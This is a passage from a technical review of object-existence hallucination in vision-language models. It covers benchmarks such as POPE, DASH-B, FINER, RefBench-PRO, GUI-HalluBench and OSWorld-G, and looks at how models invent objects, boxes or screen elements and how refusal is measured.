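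#### Do other models make the same mistakes?

Many of the pictures also misled models that were not used in the search. On average, Qwen2-VL wrongly answered "yes" 18% to 19% of the time and Llama 3.2-VL did so 11% of the time. Increasing Qwen2-VL's language model from 7 to 72 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Changing either the vision encoder or the language model changed the rate of false "yes" answers. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT with the same vision encoder but different language models had rates of 49%, 31% and 26% on the pictures found for PaliGemma using written descriptions. In another family of models, which shared a language model, the version with the CLIP encoder was wrong on 60% of the pictures and the one with a newer encoder, SigLIP, on 43%. This supports the earlier evidence that neither part is solely responsible. However, the more resistant versions also recognised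 fewer real objects (77% with SigLIP, compared with 83% with CLIP), so part of their advantage may be a greater tendency to answer "no".

Augustin and colleagues turned the pictures that misled models most widely into a benchmark, DASH-B. It has 1,341 pictures without the object named in the question, all of which had misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and a similar number with the object. PaliGemma 2 correctly rejected 97.3% of absent objects on POPE but only 40.9% on DASH-B. GPT-4o mini, the best model they tested in early 2025, rejected about 77% on DASH-B. The results show that a model can score nearly perfectly on POPE and still make large, repeatable errors, but they don't estimate how often a model errs on ordinary photographs, because the pictures were chosen for their difficulty.

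The wording of the question had a large effect on PaliGemma, whose developers had trained it on "Is [object] in the image?" When Augustin and colleagues used that wording for pictures that had misled the model, it said "yes" to 31% of them. When they asked "Can a [object] be seen in the image?" about the same pictures and objects, it said "yes" to about 87%. Training on the first wording had therefore reduced the model's false "yes" answers to that wording, but this did not carry over to the second.

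#### Training on the misleading pictures

In a small experiment, the researchers trained PaliGemma on 200 misleading pictures and 400 pictures of the real object for each category. The first version rejected 77.7% of misleading pictures from clusters left out of training, all of which had produced errors before the training. But it also missed more real objects. In Objects365, a collection where objects are often small, the share it found fell from 69.0% to 56.6%.

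The training pictures had mostly shown the real objects large and in plain view. When the researchers replaced some of them with ordinary Objects365 photographs, the model found 73.0% of the real objects, more than it had found before any training, but it rejected only 57.6% of the misleading pictures. This version raised accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy on POPE slipped from 87.2% to 86.4%, so POPE alone would not have shown that the training had helped. Scores for captioning and general questions also fell slightly.

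### Hiding the absent object in a longer question

People often ask about several things at once, and one false detail is easier to miss among true ones. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) first tested this in *FINER* with yes/no questions of increasing detail, each containing one error. On one set of photographs, InternVL3.5-14B rejected about 80% of the simplest questions but only about 20% of the most detailed. In the more detailed questions, the error could be in an attribute or a relation rather than an object, so this drop doesn't measure existence hallucination alone.

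Their main benchmark separates the types of error. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a door frame. One question is "Can you see cat and door frame?", and a second question replaces the door frame with a pillar, which isn't in the photograph. The model chooses from five answers, one that starts with "Yes" and four that start with "No, but I can see" and then list different objects. For the second question, the right answer is the "No" option that lists a cat and a door frame.

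The model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly. Guessing would succeed 4% of the time (1/5 × 1/5), and always saying "yes" would never succeed. This removes the advantage that F1 gives on POPE to models that tend to answer "yes".

In the part with several objects, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.7% of the pairs correctly on COCO photographs and 64.4% on a second collection, DOCCI. The best open model, InternVL3.5-38B, was about as good, with 77.8% and 62.3%. The smaller models show how poorly POPE predicts results on harder tests:

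| Model (scores published in 2026) | POPE accuracy | DASH-B accuracy | FINER pairs with several objects, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 88.2% | 58.0% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.4% | 74.6% | 69.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 88.6% | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 89.5% | 55.8% | 74.5% |

InternVL3.5-14B has the highest POPE score in the table but the lowest DASH-B score, not far above the 50% a model could get by always saying "yes". It does well on FINER, where the list of alternatives may help because the model can compare, for example, a door frame with a pillar. DASH-B questions offer no alternatives to the absent object.

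Some of FINER's labels are also wrong, because language models proposed the absent objects. One proposed "ground" as an absent alternative to "wall", although the photograph clearly showed the ground. Xiao and colleagues used another VLM to find such mistakes, but checked only samples by hand. Qwen2.5-VL scored about 15 percentage points lower when the false object came last in a list of three than when it came first.

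An older benchmark, NOPE (Negative Object Presence Evaluation), also focuses on absent objects, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover wrong attributes or relations. FINER does, and these were usually harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 58.2% and 49.6% on questions that test attributes rather than existence, such as "What is the dog with yellow fur standing under?" when the dog's fur was brown.

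### Naming an object and volunteering one

A yes/no question gives the model an object to check. In a free description, the model has to come up with the object itself. The two kinds of test therefore measure different probabilities:

- Question: the probability that the model says "yes" when someone asks about an absent object.
- Description: the probability that the model mentions an absent object without being asked.

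InstructBLIP said "yes" to 45% of the questions about absent objects in POPE's adversarial version, yet fewer than 4% of its short captions contained an invented object. Its captions mentioned very little, so they left out most of the objects it would have wrongly confirmed if asked.

Li and colleagues checked whether answers and captions agree. None of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP answered "no" appeared in its captions, and it answered "yes" for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned. They take this as evidence that the answers reflect what the model perceives. The result suggests that a model rarely mentions an object in a caption if it would answer "no" when asked about it. But a "yes" is a much weaker guide to what the captions contain, and the captions were so short that few objects of any kind could have appeared.

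A low error rate on questions doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions either. Suppose a photograph contains 5 of COCO's 80 categories, and a model wrongly confirms 2% of absent ones. If asked about all 75 absent categories, it would wrongly confirm 1.5 on average. If the model also tends to mention those objects when describing the photograph, its descriptions could be poor despite the low error rate. A description can also include things from outside the 80 categories, which POPE never tests.

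In captions, models mostly invented common objects, while DASH found the most misleading pictures for rare ones, with about 500 per object among the rarest categories. A plausible reason is that a model has little information about a ptarmigan, so it has little basis for rejecting one when asked, but it is also unlikely to mention one unprompted. DASH is therefore more relevant to someone who asks an image model about a particular species than to someone who wants a general description. A low error rate on POPE supports only the conclusion that the model can usually check for a common, named object in an ordinary photograph.

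### Errors in current descriptions

Finding out what models mention unprompted requires reading their descriptions. For *HalDec-Bench*, published in March 2026, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues had people check sentences from long captions by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models. The benchmark contains about 104,000 sentences, of which 16,800 contain an error. It leaves out sentences that annotators marked "unknown", for example because an object was too small to recognise.

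The strongest models made an error in about 6.5% of sentences, compared with 26.6% for the older ShareGPT4V. The paper attributes the 6.5% to GPT-5 in one place and to Gemini 3 Pro in another. At that rate, if errors were independent, a ten-sentence description would have a 49% chance of containing at least one. These figures cover every kind of error, and for many models the largest group was wrong attributes such as colour and texture, so the rate for invented objects alone must be lower.

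The benchmark mainly tests whether models can find these errors. A model receives the image and one sentence and rates how well they match on a scale from 0 to 100. The AUROC measures how often a correct sentence gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, with 50% as chance level. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 79.8% and GPT-5 77.9%, while the best open model, Llama 4, reached 72.1%. These are the most recent results covered here for leading commercial models, although both developers have since released newer models.

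Errors in descriptions by better models were harder to find. GPT-5 scored 85.4% on sentences by ShareGPT4V, 69.8% on its own and 60.4% on those by Gemini 3 Pro. A second model used as a checker is therefore most likely to miss the errors that remain in good descriptions.

Saito and colleagues also conclude that models favour their own sentences. GPT-4o is a good example, since it scored 58.2% on its own captions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.7% on the same captions. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 54.2% on its own captions is less convincing, because none of the 21 models scored above 62.2% on them, and the errors in those captions may just be subtle.

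Another result fits the explanation based on semantic priors. Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a randomly chosen image, which gave no useful information about the sentence, and measured the probability Llama 4 assigned to the sentence. On average, the incorrect sentences received higher probabilities than the correct ones. This doesn't prove that the model's priors caused the false statements, but it means that a checker with similar priors starts out biased toward accepting them.

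Models often can't locate the error in a sentence, even when told there is one. Saito and colleagues asked several models to mark the error in each sentence. The best, the largest version of Llama 4, averaged only 24.2% on their measure of how well the marked words matched those that people had marked.

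## Drawing boxes around objects that are not there

The kitchen photograph from earlier has no bowl. A user could ask a model "Is there a bowl?", ask "What colour is the bowl?" or tell it "Find the bowl". The first request leaves open whether a bowl exists, but the other two presuppose one, so a correct answer has to contradict the user. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) makes this distinction for questions. When a question presupposes an object, the model has to notice by itself that the requested information depends on something absent. "Find the bowl" is harder still, because the expected answer is a set of coordinates, which can't express that there is no bowl.

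Several papers trace invented boxes to this presupposition. Their argument has four steps:

1. "Find the bowl" takes the bowl for granted.
2. In most training data, every request of this kind has an answer.
3. Training therefore sometimes rewards a box, even a careless one, and never rewards "none".
4. As a result, the model draws a box even when it would answer "no" to "Is there a bowl?"

### Evidence for the presupposition argument

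The evidence about training data is good. Models learn to locate things partly from referring expressions, descriptions that pick out an object, such as "the vase on the right". Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* that the standard collections, RefCOCO and its relatives, assume that the described object exists. Rex-Omni can write "None", but Jiang and colleagues drew its training requests from phrases already in each image's annotations. The model may have learned "None" from HumanRef, one of its public training sets, in which 13% of the training expressions have no target.

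Requests without an answer are also hard to collect, because a missing label does not mean that the object is absent. *Discriminative Learning of Open-Vocabulary Object Retrieval and Localization by Negative Phrase Augmentation*, a 2017 paper, gives the example of a region labelled "man", which is not a negative example for "person" even though it lacks that label. A region labelled "dog" is a safe negative for "cat", because nothing is both.

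The claim about rewards follows from the data, because if every target exists, even a random box will occasionally overlap the right object, while "None" is always wrong. Rex-Omni's second training stage has a related gap, since its reward for boxes divides by the number of real boxes and is therefore undefined when a request has no target.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the last step in *RefBench-PRO*, using 1,000 descriptions of things absent from crowded, high-resolution photographs. They gave the same models each description twice, asking once for a box if the object existed and once for a "yes" or "no".

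| Model | Correctly gave no box | Correctly answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.8% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 21.3% | 46.8% |

For at least 52% of the descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL drew a box around an object but answered "no" when asked directly whether the object was there. This supports the argument that the model draws boxes around absent objects because the word "find" presupposes that they exist. But the model also answered "yes" to the direct question for about 45% of the descriptions, and the presupposition in "find" can't explain those errors.

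The correct answer to every yes/no question was "no", so a model could score anywhere from 0% by always saying "yes" to 100% by always saying "no". Gao and colleagues describe the scores as close to random guessing, but the scores alone don't show that the models were guessing. To separate poor perception from a tendency towards one answer, they would also have to ask about objects that are present.

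A reasoning trace can show how the presupposition affects a model's answer. In *GroundingME*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-VL-235B a description of a light-haired boy in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the boy in the photograph wore short sleeves and blue shorts. In one attempt, the model listed the mismatches and correctly answered that nobody fitted the description. In another, it noted the same mismatches, suggested that the description might contain an error, and boxed the boy because he was the closest match. A helpful person might do the same, so this mistake is less obvious than drawing a box on bare floor.

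### Scored boxes and written coordinates

An open-vocabulary detector accepts any category name or phrase as text. Grounding DINO, a widely used one, proposes many candidate boxes and scores how well each matches the words of the request. As with conventional detectors, the user discards every box that scores below a threshold, and if no box passes, the output is empty. The detector therefore needs no special word for "absent", and a user can make it stricter by raising the threshold, without retraining it.

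The threshold is hard to choose. For their comparison with VLMs, Jiang and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that gave Grounding DINO its best F1 score. It was 0.37 on COCO and 0.21 on LVIS, a collection with 1,203 categories, many of them rare. If the best candidate for "bowl" in the kitchen is a cup with a score of 0.30, Grounding DINO correctly returns nothing at the COCO threshold but draws a box around the cup at the LVIS threshold. Every category requested in these tests was present, and including absent ones would probably have favoured higher thresholds.

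A score threshold can't filter out wrong boxes if they score as highly as right ones. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) shows false positives with relatively high scores from several detectors, including Grounding DINO. Longer descriptions make this problem worse. When Jiang and colleagues prompted Grounding DINO with "red apple", it boxed every apple in the picture. Grounding DINO can return no boxes, but in RefBench-PRO it did so for only 0.1% of the absent targets, fewer than any VLM in the table above, because the photographs contained plenty of things that matched some of the words.

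VLMs handle such descriptions much better. On HumanRef expressions that have a target, Grounding DINO had an F1 of 28.0%, compared with 72.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 85.4% for Rex-Omni. But a VLM that writes coordinates as text usually has no reliable score to threshold, and it can refuse only if it is likely enough to generate "none".

How probable a refusal must be before the model gives one depends on the output format. Rex-Omni writes "None" where a box's first coordinate, its left edge, would otherwise go. Suppose it gives "None" a probability of 20% and divides the other 80% equally among ten possible left edges. Each edge then has 8%, so a model that always picks the most probable token writes "None", even though the total probability of a box is four times as high. If a model in this format almost never refuses, it must either give "None" a very low probability or give one left edge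 of the false box a fairly high one. *PostAlign* (2025) makes refusal a more explicit choice by training a dedicated rejection token that replaces the location token when the object is absent.

Some systems combine both approaches. In *Rex-Thinker*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first use a detector to box every object of the requested category. A VLM based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B then checks each candidate against the description and selects those that match, if any. For "the person wearing a blue shirt", it would check each person in turn. They trained the VLM on 90,824 written examples of such checks and report significantly fewer hallucinated outputs, especially when nothing matches.

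The VLM in such a system no longer has to generate coordinates, but it can't select an object that the detector missed. It can also refuse too often. Yang and colleagues tested CRS, another system in which a VLM, here Qwen3-VL-4B, filters a detector's candidates. In one test, CRS correctly refused 89.5% of absent targets, against 77.2% for Qwen3-VL-4B alone. But it answered only 56.3% of all requests correctly, against 72.4% for Qwen3-VL-4B alone, so it must have failed on many objects that were there.

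### How a test can hide the error

In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, 10 contain a bowl. Model A draws one box in every photograph, and the box is correct whenever there is a bowl. Model B draws a correct box in 9 of the 10 photographs with a bowl and answers "none" for the other 91.

| | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 photographs with a bowl | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
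| All 100 photographs | 10% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A test on the 10 photographs ranks A first, although 90 of its 100 boxes are hallucinations in ordinary use.

Whether COCO exposes this error depends on how researchers use it. In the usual evaluation, a detector looks for all 80 categories in every image, so a box for an absent category lowers its precision. In the Rex-Omni comparison, researchers asked VLMs only for the categories present in each image, as in the first row of the table. This may be partly because most of the VLMs did better with one category per request, and asking about all 80 categories in 5,000 images would take 400,000 requests.

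The same approach would take about 24 million requests on LVIS, and many of the answers would be impossible to score. Annotators confirmed the absence of only some categories in each image, and the standard evaluation ignores boxes for categories that nobody checked. Jiang and colleagues again asked only for categories that were present, so Rex-Omni's precision of 78.1% on LVIS does not measure how the model responds to requests for absent objects.

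Traditional referring-expression tests contain no absent targets. One subset of HumanRef does contain them, but the Rex-Omni evaluation used only the other five. These choices are reasonable for measuring how well a model locates things, but they leave Rex-Omni without a published refusal rate, even though its output format allows refusal.

### Tests with absent targets

The largest of these tests is gRefCOCO, which extends RefCOCO to descriptions that match several objects or none. In the version that *GREx* (2026) describes, 34,537 of the 259,859 expressions have no target. Without restrictions, annotators tended to write simple no-target expressions, so *GRES* (2023), which introduced the collection, required each one to relate to the image. Annotators who couldn't think of one could borrow a deceptive expression from another image.

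The main measure is no-target accuracy, the share of absent targets for which the model correctly gives no location. A second measure, confusingly called precision, is the share of all requests for which the model gives a matching box for every target and no extra boxes. *GREC* (2023) adapted older systems by adding a score threshold, but the adapted systems scored well below the roughly 85% that the older systems had reached on RefCOCO.

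HumanRef, a dataset from *Referring to Any Person* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers only people. It includes 1,000 test expressions and 13,310 training expressions that describe nobody in the image. For the training expressions, a language model altered real descriptions, for example changing "the person wearing a blue hat" to "the person wearing a red hat". The researchers then had Molmo, a VLM, look for the altered person, and kept the expression only if Molmo found nobody. This removes descriptions that happen to fit someone, but it also removes every case in which Molmo hallucinated a match, and those would be the most instructive examples. People annotated the test expressions separately.

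The D³ benchmark tests described object detection, which pairs each description with several images, including unrelated ones. Its "absence" category contains descriptions of objects that lack something, such as "refrigerator without fruit", so the refrigerator may well be in the picture. Yang and colleagues measured an average precision of 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 34.8% for Qwen3-VL-4B over all descriptions. This score falls both when a model misses objects and when it invents them, so it is a poor measure of existence hallucination.

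Refusal rates are more informative. The table compares the Qwen models on four tests, including FineCops-Ref, which creates absent targets by editing images or changing part of a description:

| Test | Absent targets | Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused | Qwen3-VL refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| gRefCOCO (validation part) | related to the image, sometimes deceptive | 6.4% | 77.2% (4B) |
| FineCops-Ref | edited image or altered description | 5.3% | 58.3% (4B) |
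| RefBench-PRO | detailed description, crowded scene | 3.1% | 15.8% (8B) |
| GroundingME | long description with a subtle error | 0.5% | 0% (4B and 8B) |

When asked to locate an object that isn't there, Qwen2.5-VL almost always draws a box. Qwen3-VL has clearly learned to refuse, but how often it refuses depends on the test. The tests differ in their prompts and in the difficulty of their descriptions, which may explain part of the variation.

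Larger models were not consistently better. On gRefCOCO, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL refused 65.7% of absent targets, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter version. All six sizes of Qwen3-VL scored 0% on GroundingME's 201 refusal cases, as did 10 of the other 19 models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 7.0%. These figures are for models answering without a reasoning trace. With a trace, the largest Qwen3-VL averaged 5.7%. It reached 15.9% when it also picked the best-reasoned of its own 16 attempts.

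In most of GroundingME's refusal cases, the description gets a real object's appearance, parts, text or state wrong, as with the boy in shorts. A model that boxes him has found a real boy but missed that the clothes are wrong, which is closer to an attribute error than to inventing an object. The same applies to HumanRef's hats. In the FineCops-Ref examples that Yang and colleagues used for training, only 36% of the negative descriptions had a change to the object itself. A model could score 0% on GroundingME's refusal cases and still correctly answer "none" when asked to find a bowl in the kitchen.

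A refusal rate is also hard to interpret without the rate of false refusals. RefBench-PRO counts any answer without a box as a correct refusal, so a model that often fails to produce boxes would score well without recognizing that the target is absent. InternVL3-8B refused more often than Qwen3-VL-8B, but its accuracy on targets that were present was 20.1%, compared with 71.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. For some models, including GPT-5 and Rex-Thinker, Gao and colleagues report no refusal score but calculate the overall average as if it were zero.

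### Adding requests that have no answer

If models make this error because their training data lacks unanswerable requests, adding some should reduce it. For GroundingME, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 30,000 examples from RefCOCOg, a collection of longer referring expressions, with some descriptions altered so that they matched nothing in the image. With one altered description for every eight real ones, the model refused 83.5% of requests for absent targets in new RefCOCOg images, up from 30.5%. Accuracy on real targets also rose, from 88.2% to 90.4%. With two altered descriptions for every real one, refusals reached 97.3%, but accuracy on real targets fell to 83.1%.

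The improvement carried over poorly to harder pictures. On GroundingME, the trained models refused at most 27.9% of absent targets, and accuracy on real targets fell from 38.8% to 33.0% or less. Yang and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on FineCops-Ref with ordinary supervised training. The model refused 95.4% of absent targets on FineCops-Ref but only 12.8% on gRefCOCO. It may have learned to recognise the style of altered descriptions instead of comparing them with the image. Giving it the descriptions without the images would test this.

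The same training also reduced the model's accuracy on real FineCops-Ref targets from 73.6% to 30.1%. A model can easily learn to refuse too often because "none" is one short answer, while a box needs four suitable numbers. Yang and colleagues' own method, which penalises false refusals, raised refusals from 5.3% to 61.1% and kept accuracy on real targets at 69.6%. The model's score on POPE's yes/no questions went from 83.6% to 83.7%. This fits the presupposition argument, since the training greatly changed how the model answered "find the X" but barely changed how it answered "is there an X?"

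They also call a model with a higher overall score "strictly superior", but which model scores higher depends on how often the target is missing. FineCops-Ref has three present targets for every absent one. At that ratio, their method answers 67.4% of requests correctly, compared with 62.5% for standard reinforcement learning. The standard method refused 80.0% of absent targets but located only 56.9% of real ones, so with equal numbers of each it would lead by 68% to 65%. The two methods break even when about 40% of requests are for absent targets.

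## Locating buttons and icons that are not on the screen

If a user asks for November 17 in a calendar that doesn't show it, a grounding model should answer that the date isn't there. *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, CVPR 2026) gives the example of a model that instead returns a spot in the calendar and calls it November 17. The paper calls this a "fabricated" hallucination, which is another term for an existence hallucination.

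Their other type, "confusion", means picking the wrong one of two similar elements, such as a button for searching with the camera when the user wanted the camera app. The requested element exists in these cases, so confusion is closer to an attribute error. Tao and colleagues used the word in nearly the opposite sense, for clicks that belong to no icon.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for both types, GUI-HalluBench, with 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese cases from phones, websites and desktop programs. About 60% of the cases test fabrication, using requests for something absent, and 40% test confusion. Zhang and colleagues say they chose this split because fabrication is more common in real use, but they give no figures.

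### Building the test cases

Zhang and colleagues started with about 5,000 screenshots:

1. Detection software listed the icons and text on each screenshot, and people corrected the list.
2. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Max judged whether each screen suited a test case and of which type. A screenshot stayed in only if all three found it suitable.
3. The same three models each suggested a request. An annotator, who didn't know which model had written which, chose one and edited it where necessary.
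4. Three more annotators checked the result and kept it only if they all agreed, which they did 96.7% of the time.

For a fabricated case, the element had to suit the app but be missing from the list. For a phone's control centre, the models suggested "Dark Mode", "Battery Saver" and "Security Lock" icons, and the annotator chose "Security Lock". Like POPE's adversarial questions, such requests test semantic priors. But this control centre has a lock icon for screen rotation, so a model that returns that icon's position may have misunderstood "Security Lock" rather than invented an element.

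The main measure for fabricated cases is the rejection rate, the share of absent targets that the model refuses.

A refusal must contain no coordinates and must state that the element is missing or that the model can't locate it. A program searches for coordinates and for phrases such as "not found", and a language model judges the unclear answers. In confusion cases, the measure is the share of targets that the model locates correctly. These are some of the English results:

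| Model | Main purpose | Absent targets refused | Targets located despite a similar element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | general | 71.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | general | 69.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general | 67.8% | 62.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | screens | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| JEDI-7B | screens | 43.5% | 63.3% |
| UI-TARS-7B | screens | 41.1% | 50.8% |
| SeeClick | screens | 25.1% | 38.3% |

There are about 600 absent targets in English, so one percentage point is about six cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 were scored on a test they had helped to write, which may have raised or lowered their scores.

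Zhang and colleagues conclude that the commercial models don't lead, which is true of the averages. But among models without one of the paper's own remedies, Gemini 2.0 had the highest rejection rate in both languages. The commercial models fell behind on average because they were worse at locating elements that were on the screen.

### A prompt with no way to refuse

The prompt gives the model a description and asks for coordinates. It ends with "The output must be only [x1,y1,x2,y2]", so a model can refuse only by breaking this format rule. The rejection rate therefore depends on both whether the model notices that the element is missing and whether it then breaks the rule. A model that noticed every missing element but always followed the rule would score 0%.

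Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VenusBench-GD*, gave models a permitted way to refuse. Their prompt asks for a point and adds that the output should be [-1,-1] if the task is infeasible. Models should find it easier to refuse under this prompt, but several refused far less often than on GUI-HalluBench. They also did poorly on OSWorld-G, a set of 564 requests about desktop screenshots, 54 of them infeasible. The OSWorld-G figures here are those that Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, list:

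| Model | GUI-HalluBench, English | VenusBench-GD, English | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% | 63.8% | 53.7% |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 62.5% | not tested | 0.0% |
| JEDI-7B | 43.5% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 41.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGround-7B | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. VenusBench-GD counts only the prescribed refusal, so a model that writes "there is no such icon" in its own words gets no credit, while GUI-HalluBench would accept it. That would explain the results only if UI-TARS wrote such sentences in 41% of cases, under a prompt that asked only for coordinates. Such behaviour seems odd for a model that never refused in the other two tests. The GUI-HalluBench rates for specialised models need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

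Annotators made the 900 refusal cases in VenusBench-GD by changing a detail in real requests. For example, "the blue circular icon in the upper left corner" became the one in the upper right corner. As in GroundingME, a model that returns the original icon has overlooked a wrong detail rather than invented an element. The prompt's only example of an infeasible task is one "not related to the image", and this request is clearly related to it. A reasonable reading of the prompt is therefore that [-1,-1] is meant for something else.

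Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest of the models on these cases, at 78.1%, and people scored 17.8 percentage points higher. Among commercial models, GPT-4o refused 43.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 30.3%. Those three models located only 7% to 19% of the targets in the benchmark's basic tasks, so they were not yet very useful for clicking under this prompt.

Refusal scores for newer commercial models are hard to find. Their high scores on ScreenSpot-Pro don't measure refusal, since every request in that benchmark has a target.

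### Why models trained for screens refuse less

Most datasets for training screen models contain no requests for elements that are missing from the screen. In *GroundGUI*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared 14 datasets and found such requests in only two, JEDI and their own ScreenRef. For ScreenRef, they paired instructions with random screenshots, then used a model to confirm that the target was absent. Many of these pairs are probably easy to reject, because an instruction for a spreadsheet rarely suits a music player. *LookAgain* (2026) creates more realistic cases by overwriting the target in its original screenshot.

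Rewards can also discourage refusal. After ordinary training, the GroundGUI model was trained with reinforcement learning on 12,000 examples from a dataset without absent targets. A click inside the target's box received a reward of 1, and any other response, including a refusal, received 0. The final model refused 12 of OSWorld-G's 54 absent targets (22.2%), which is still more than most specialised models.

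The clearest evidence comes from comparing models before and after specialised training. In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 350,000 examples from video tutorials. They had also collected examples with absent targets but left them out of this training. On OSWorld-G, the model located 62.4% of present targets before training and 68.0% after, but the number of absent targets it correctly refused to locate fell from 3 of 54 to none.

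Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate fell from 53.7% to 37.0% after they trained it with their own method. The rate was 0% in three versions of GUI-Libra, another model built on Qwen3-VL-8B. One of those versions still scored 56.6% overall, compared with 57.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, because it located more of the targets that were present. A developer who looked only at the overall score would hardly notice that the model had stopped refusing.

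Specialisation doesn't always have this effect. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a screen model, refused 44.4% of absent targets on OSWorld-G. On VenusBench-GD, UI-Venus-Ground-72B refused 51.3%, although its 7-billion-parameter version refused none. Large commercial systems can also fail to refuse. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports a 0% refusal rate on OSWorld-G for Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent.

### Does poor parsing cause inventions?

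Zhang and colleagues argue that models invent elements because they are bad at parsing, or listing every element on a screen with its position. They tested parsing on the same screenshots, counting an element as found if the model's box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.5. The parsing score averages precision, recall and how well the model describes the elements it found.

The paper's main evidence is a rank correlation between models, which is 1 if the models have the same order on both measures and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between the average parsing score and the average score on hallucination cases is 0.88. But the hallucination average includes the confusion cases, where the model has to locate something that is there, and a model that draws good boxes when parsing should do well at that too. The correlation between parsing and English refusals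 alone is only 0.51. For the 11 models that have published parsing scores and none of the paper's remedies, it works out at 0.33.

The theory fits individual models poorly. GPT-4o had the second-lowest parsing score of the 11 models (20.2%) but the second-highest English rejection rate. CogAgent and Claude parsed about equally well (38.4% and 37.7%), but CogAgent rejected 33.6% of absent targets and Claude rejected 66.7%.

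A likely reason is that the parsing score mostly measures how well a model draws boxes. GPT-4o may recognise nearly everything on a screen and still score poorly because its boxes are in the wrong places. To reject a request for November 17, it only has to know which dates are visible, not exactly where they are.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which ability affects the other. General models have seen many kinds of question, including some where the right answer is "no", and this could make them better at refusing regardless of how well they parse the screen. Zhang and colleagues could run a better test by giving each model the correct list of elements along with the request, since people have already corrected that list for every screenshot. If poor parsing causes most inventions, most of them should then disappear.

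### Two remedies

The first remedy changes only the prompt. The model must list all icons and text with their coordinates, then use the list to locate the requested element. This is sensible, because listing every date in a calendar should reveal that November 17 isn't among them. But the prompt still ends by requiring the model to output only four coordinate numbers, which contradicts the instruction to write a list, and it still gives the model no way to refuse.

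The prompt had little effect on refusals. GPT-4o's rate rose from 69.4% to 70.2%, about five more cases out of 600, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 67.8% to 68.5%. Claude had the largest increase, from 66.7% to 69.2%. For all four models, in both languages, the prompt improved results more on the confusion cases than on refusals, although Zhang and colleagues write that the effect is particularly evident in the rejection rates. Their illustration of the method doesn't support that claim either, because it prints the same coordinates for the wrong answer and the corrected one, presumably by mistake.

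The second remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Zhang and colleagues used about 1.24 million examples. Most came from public datasets, 20,000 were new parsing examples, and 10,000 were new hallucination cases made in much the same way as the benchmark's. English results improved for both models:

| Model | Boxes correct when parsing | Absent targets refused | Targets located despite a similar element |
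|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.6% → 58.4% | 67.8% → 74.3% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 20.4% → 58.2% | 64.0% → 67.9% | 58.5% → 68.6% |

This improvement is more than a stronger tendency to refuse, because both models located more targets in the confusion cases. Every target is present in those cases, so a model that had only become more cautious would have located fewer.

The results don't show that better parsing reduced hallucination, because the training taught parsing and refusal at the same time. The table even suggests that parsing and rejection are not closely linked, since InternVL's parsing precision almost tripled but its rejection rate rose by less than four percentage points. Training one copy of the model on only the parsing examples and another on only the hallucination cases would separate the two effects.

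The training cases also resemble the test cases. Their screenshots come from different sources, but the same procedure produced both sets of requests, so the gain may be limited to this style of request, as it largely was for the altered descriptions in FineCops-Ref. Results on OSWorld-G or VenusBench-GD would show whether the gain carries over, but GUI-HalluBench reports none for the fine-tuned models.

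### One model with three refusal rates

GUI-HalluBench doesn't report false refusals, but its results put an upper limit on them. GPT-4o located 47.2% of the present targets in English, so it falsely refused at most 52.8% of them. VenusBench-GD doesn't report false refusals either, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B located 75.8% of the targets in its basic tasks, so it falsely refused at most about 24% of those.

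OSWorld-G gives some indirect evidence, because three reports tested the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and got very different refusal rates. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.9%, which is one refusal in 54. The T2T report counted three, and Liu and colleagues' 53.7% corresponds to 29. From the overall scores, one can calculate how many of the 510 present targets the model located in each case:

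| Source | Absent targets refused | Present targets located | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* | 1 of 54 | about 323 of 510 (63%) | 57.4% |
| Xie and colleagues (T2T) | 3 of 54 | 318 of 510 (62%) | 56.9% |
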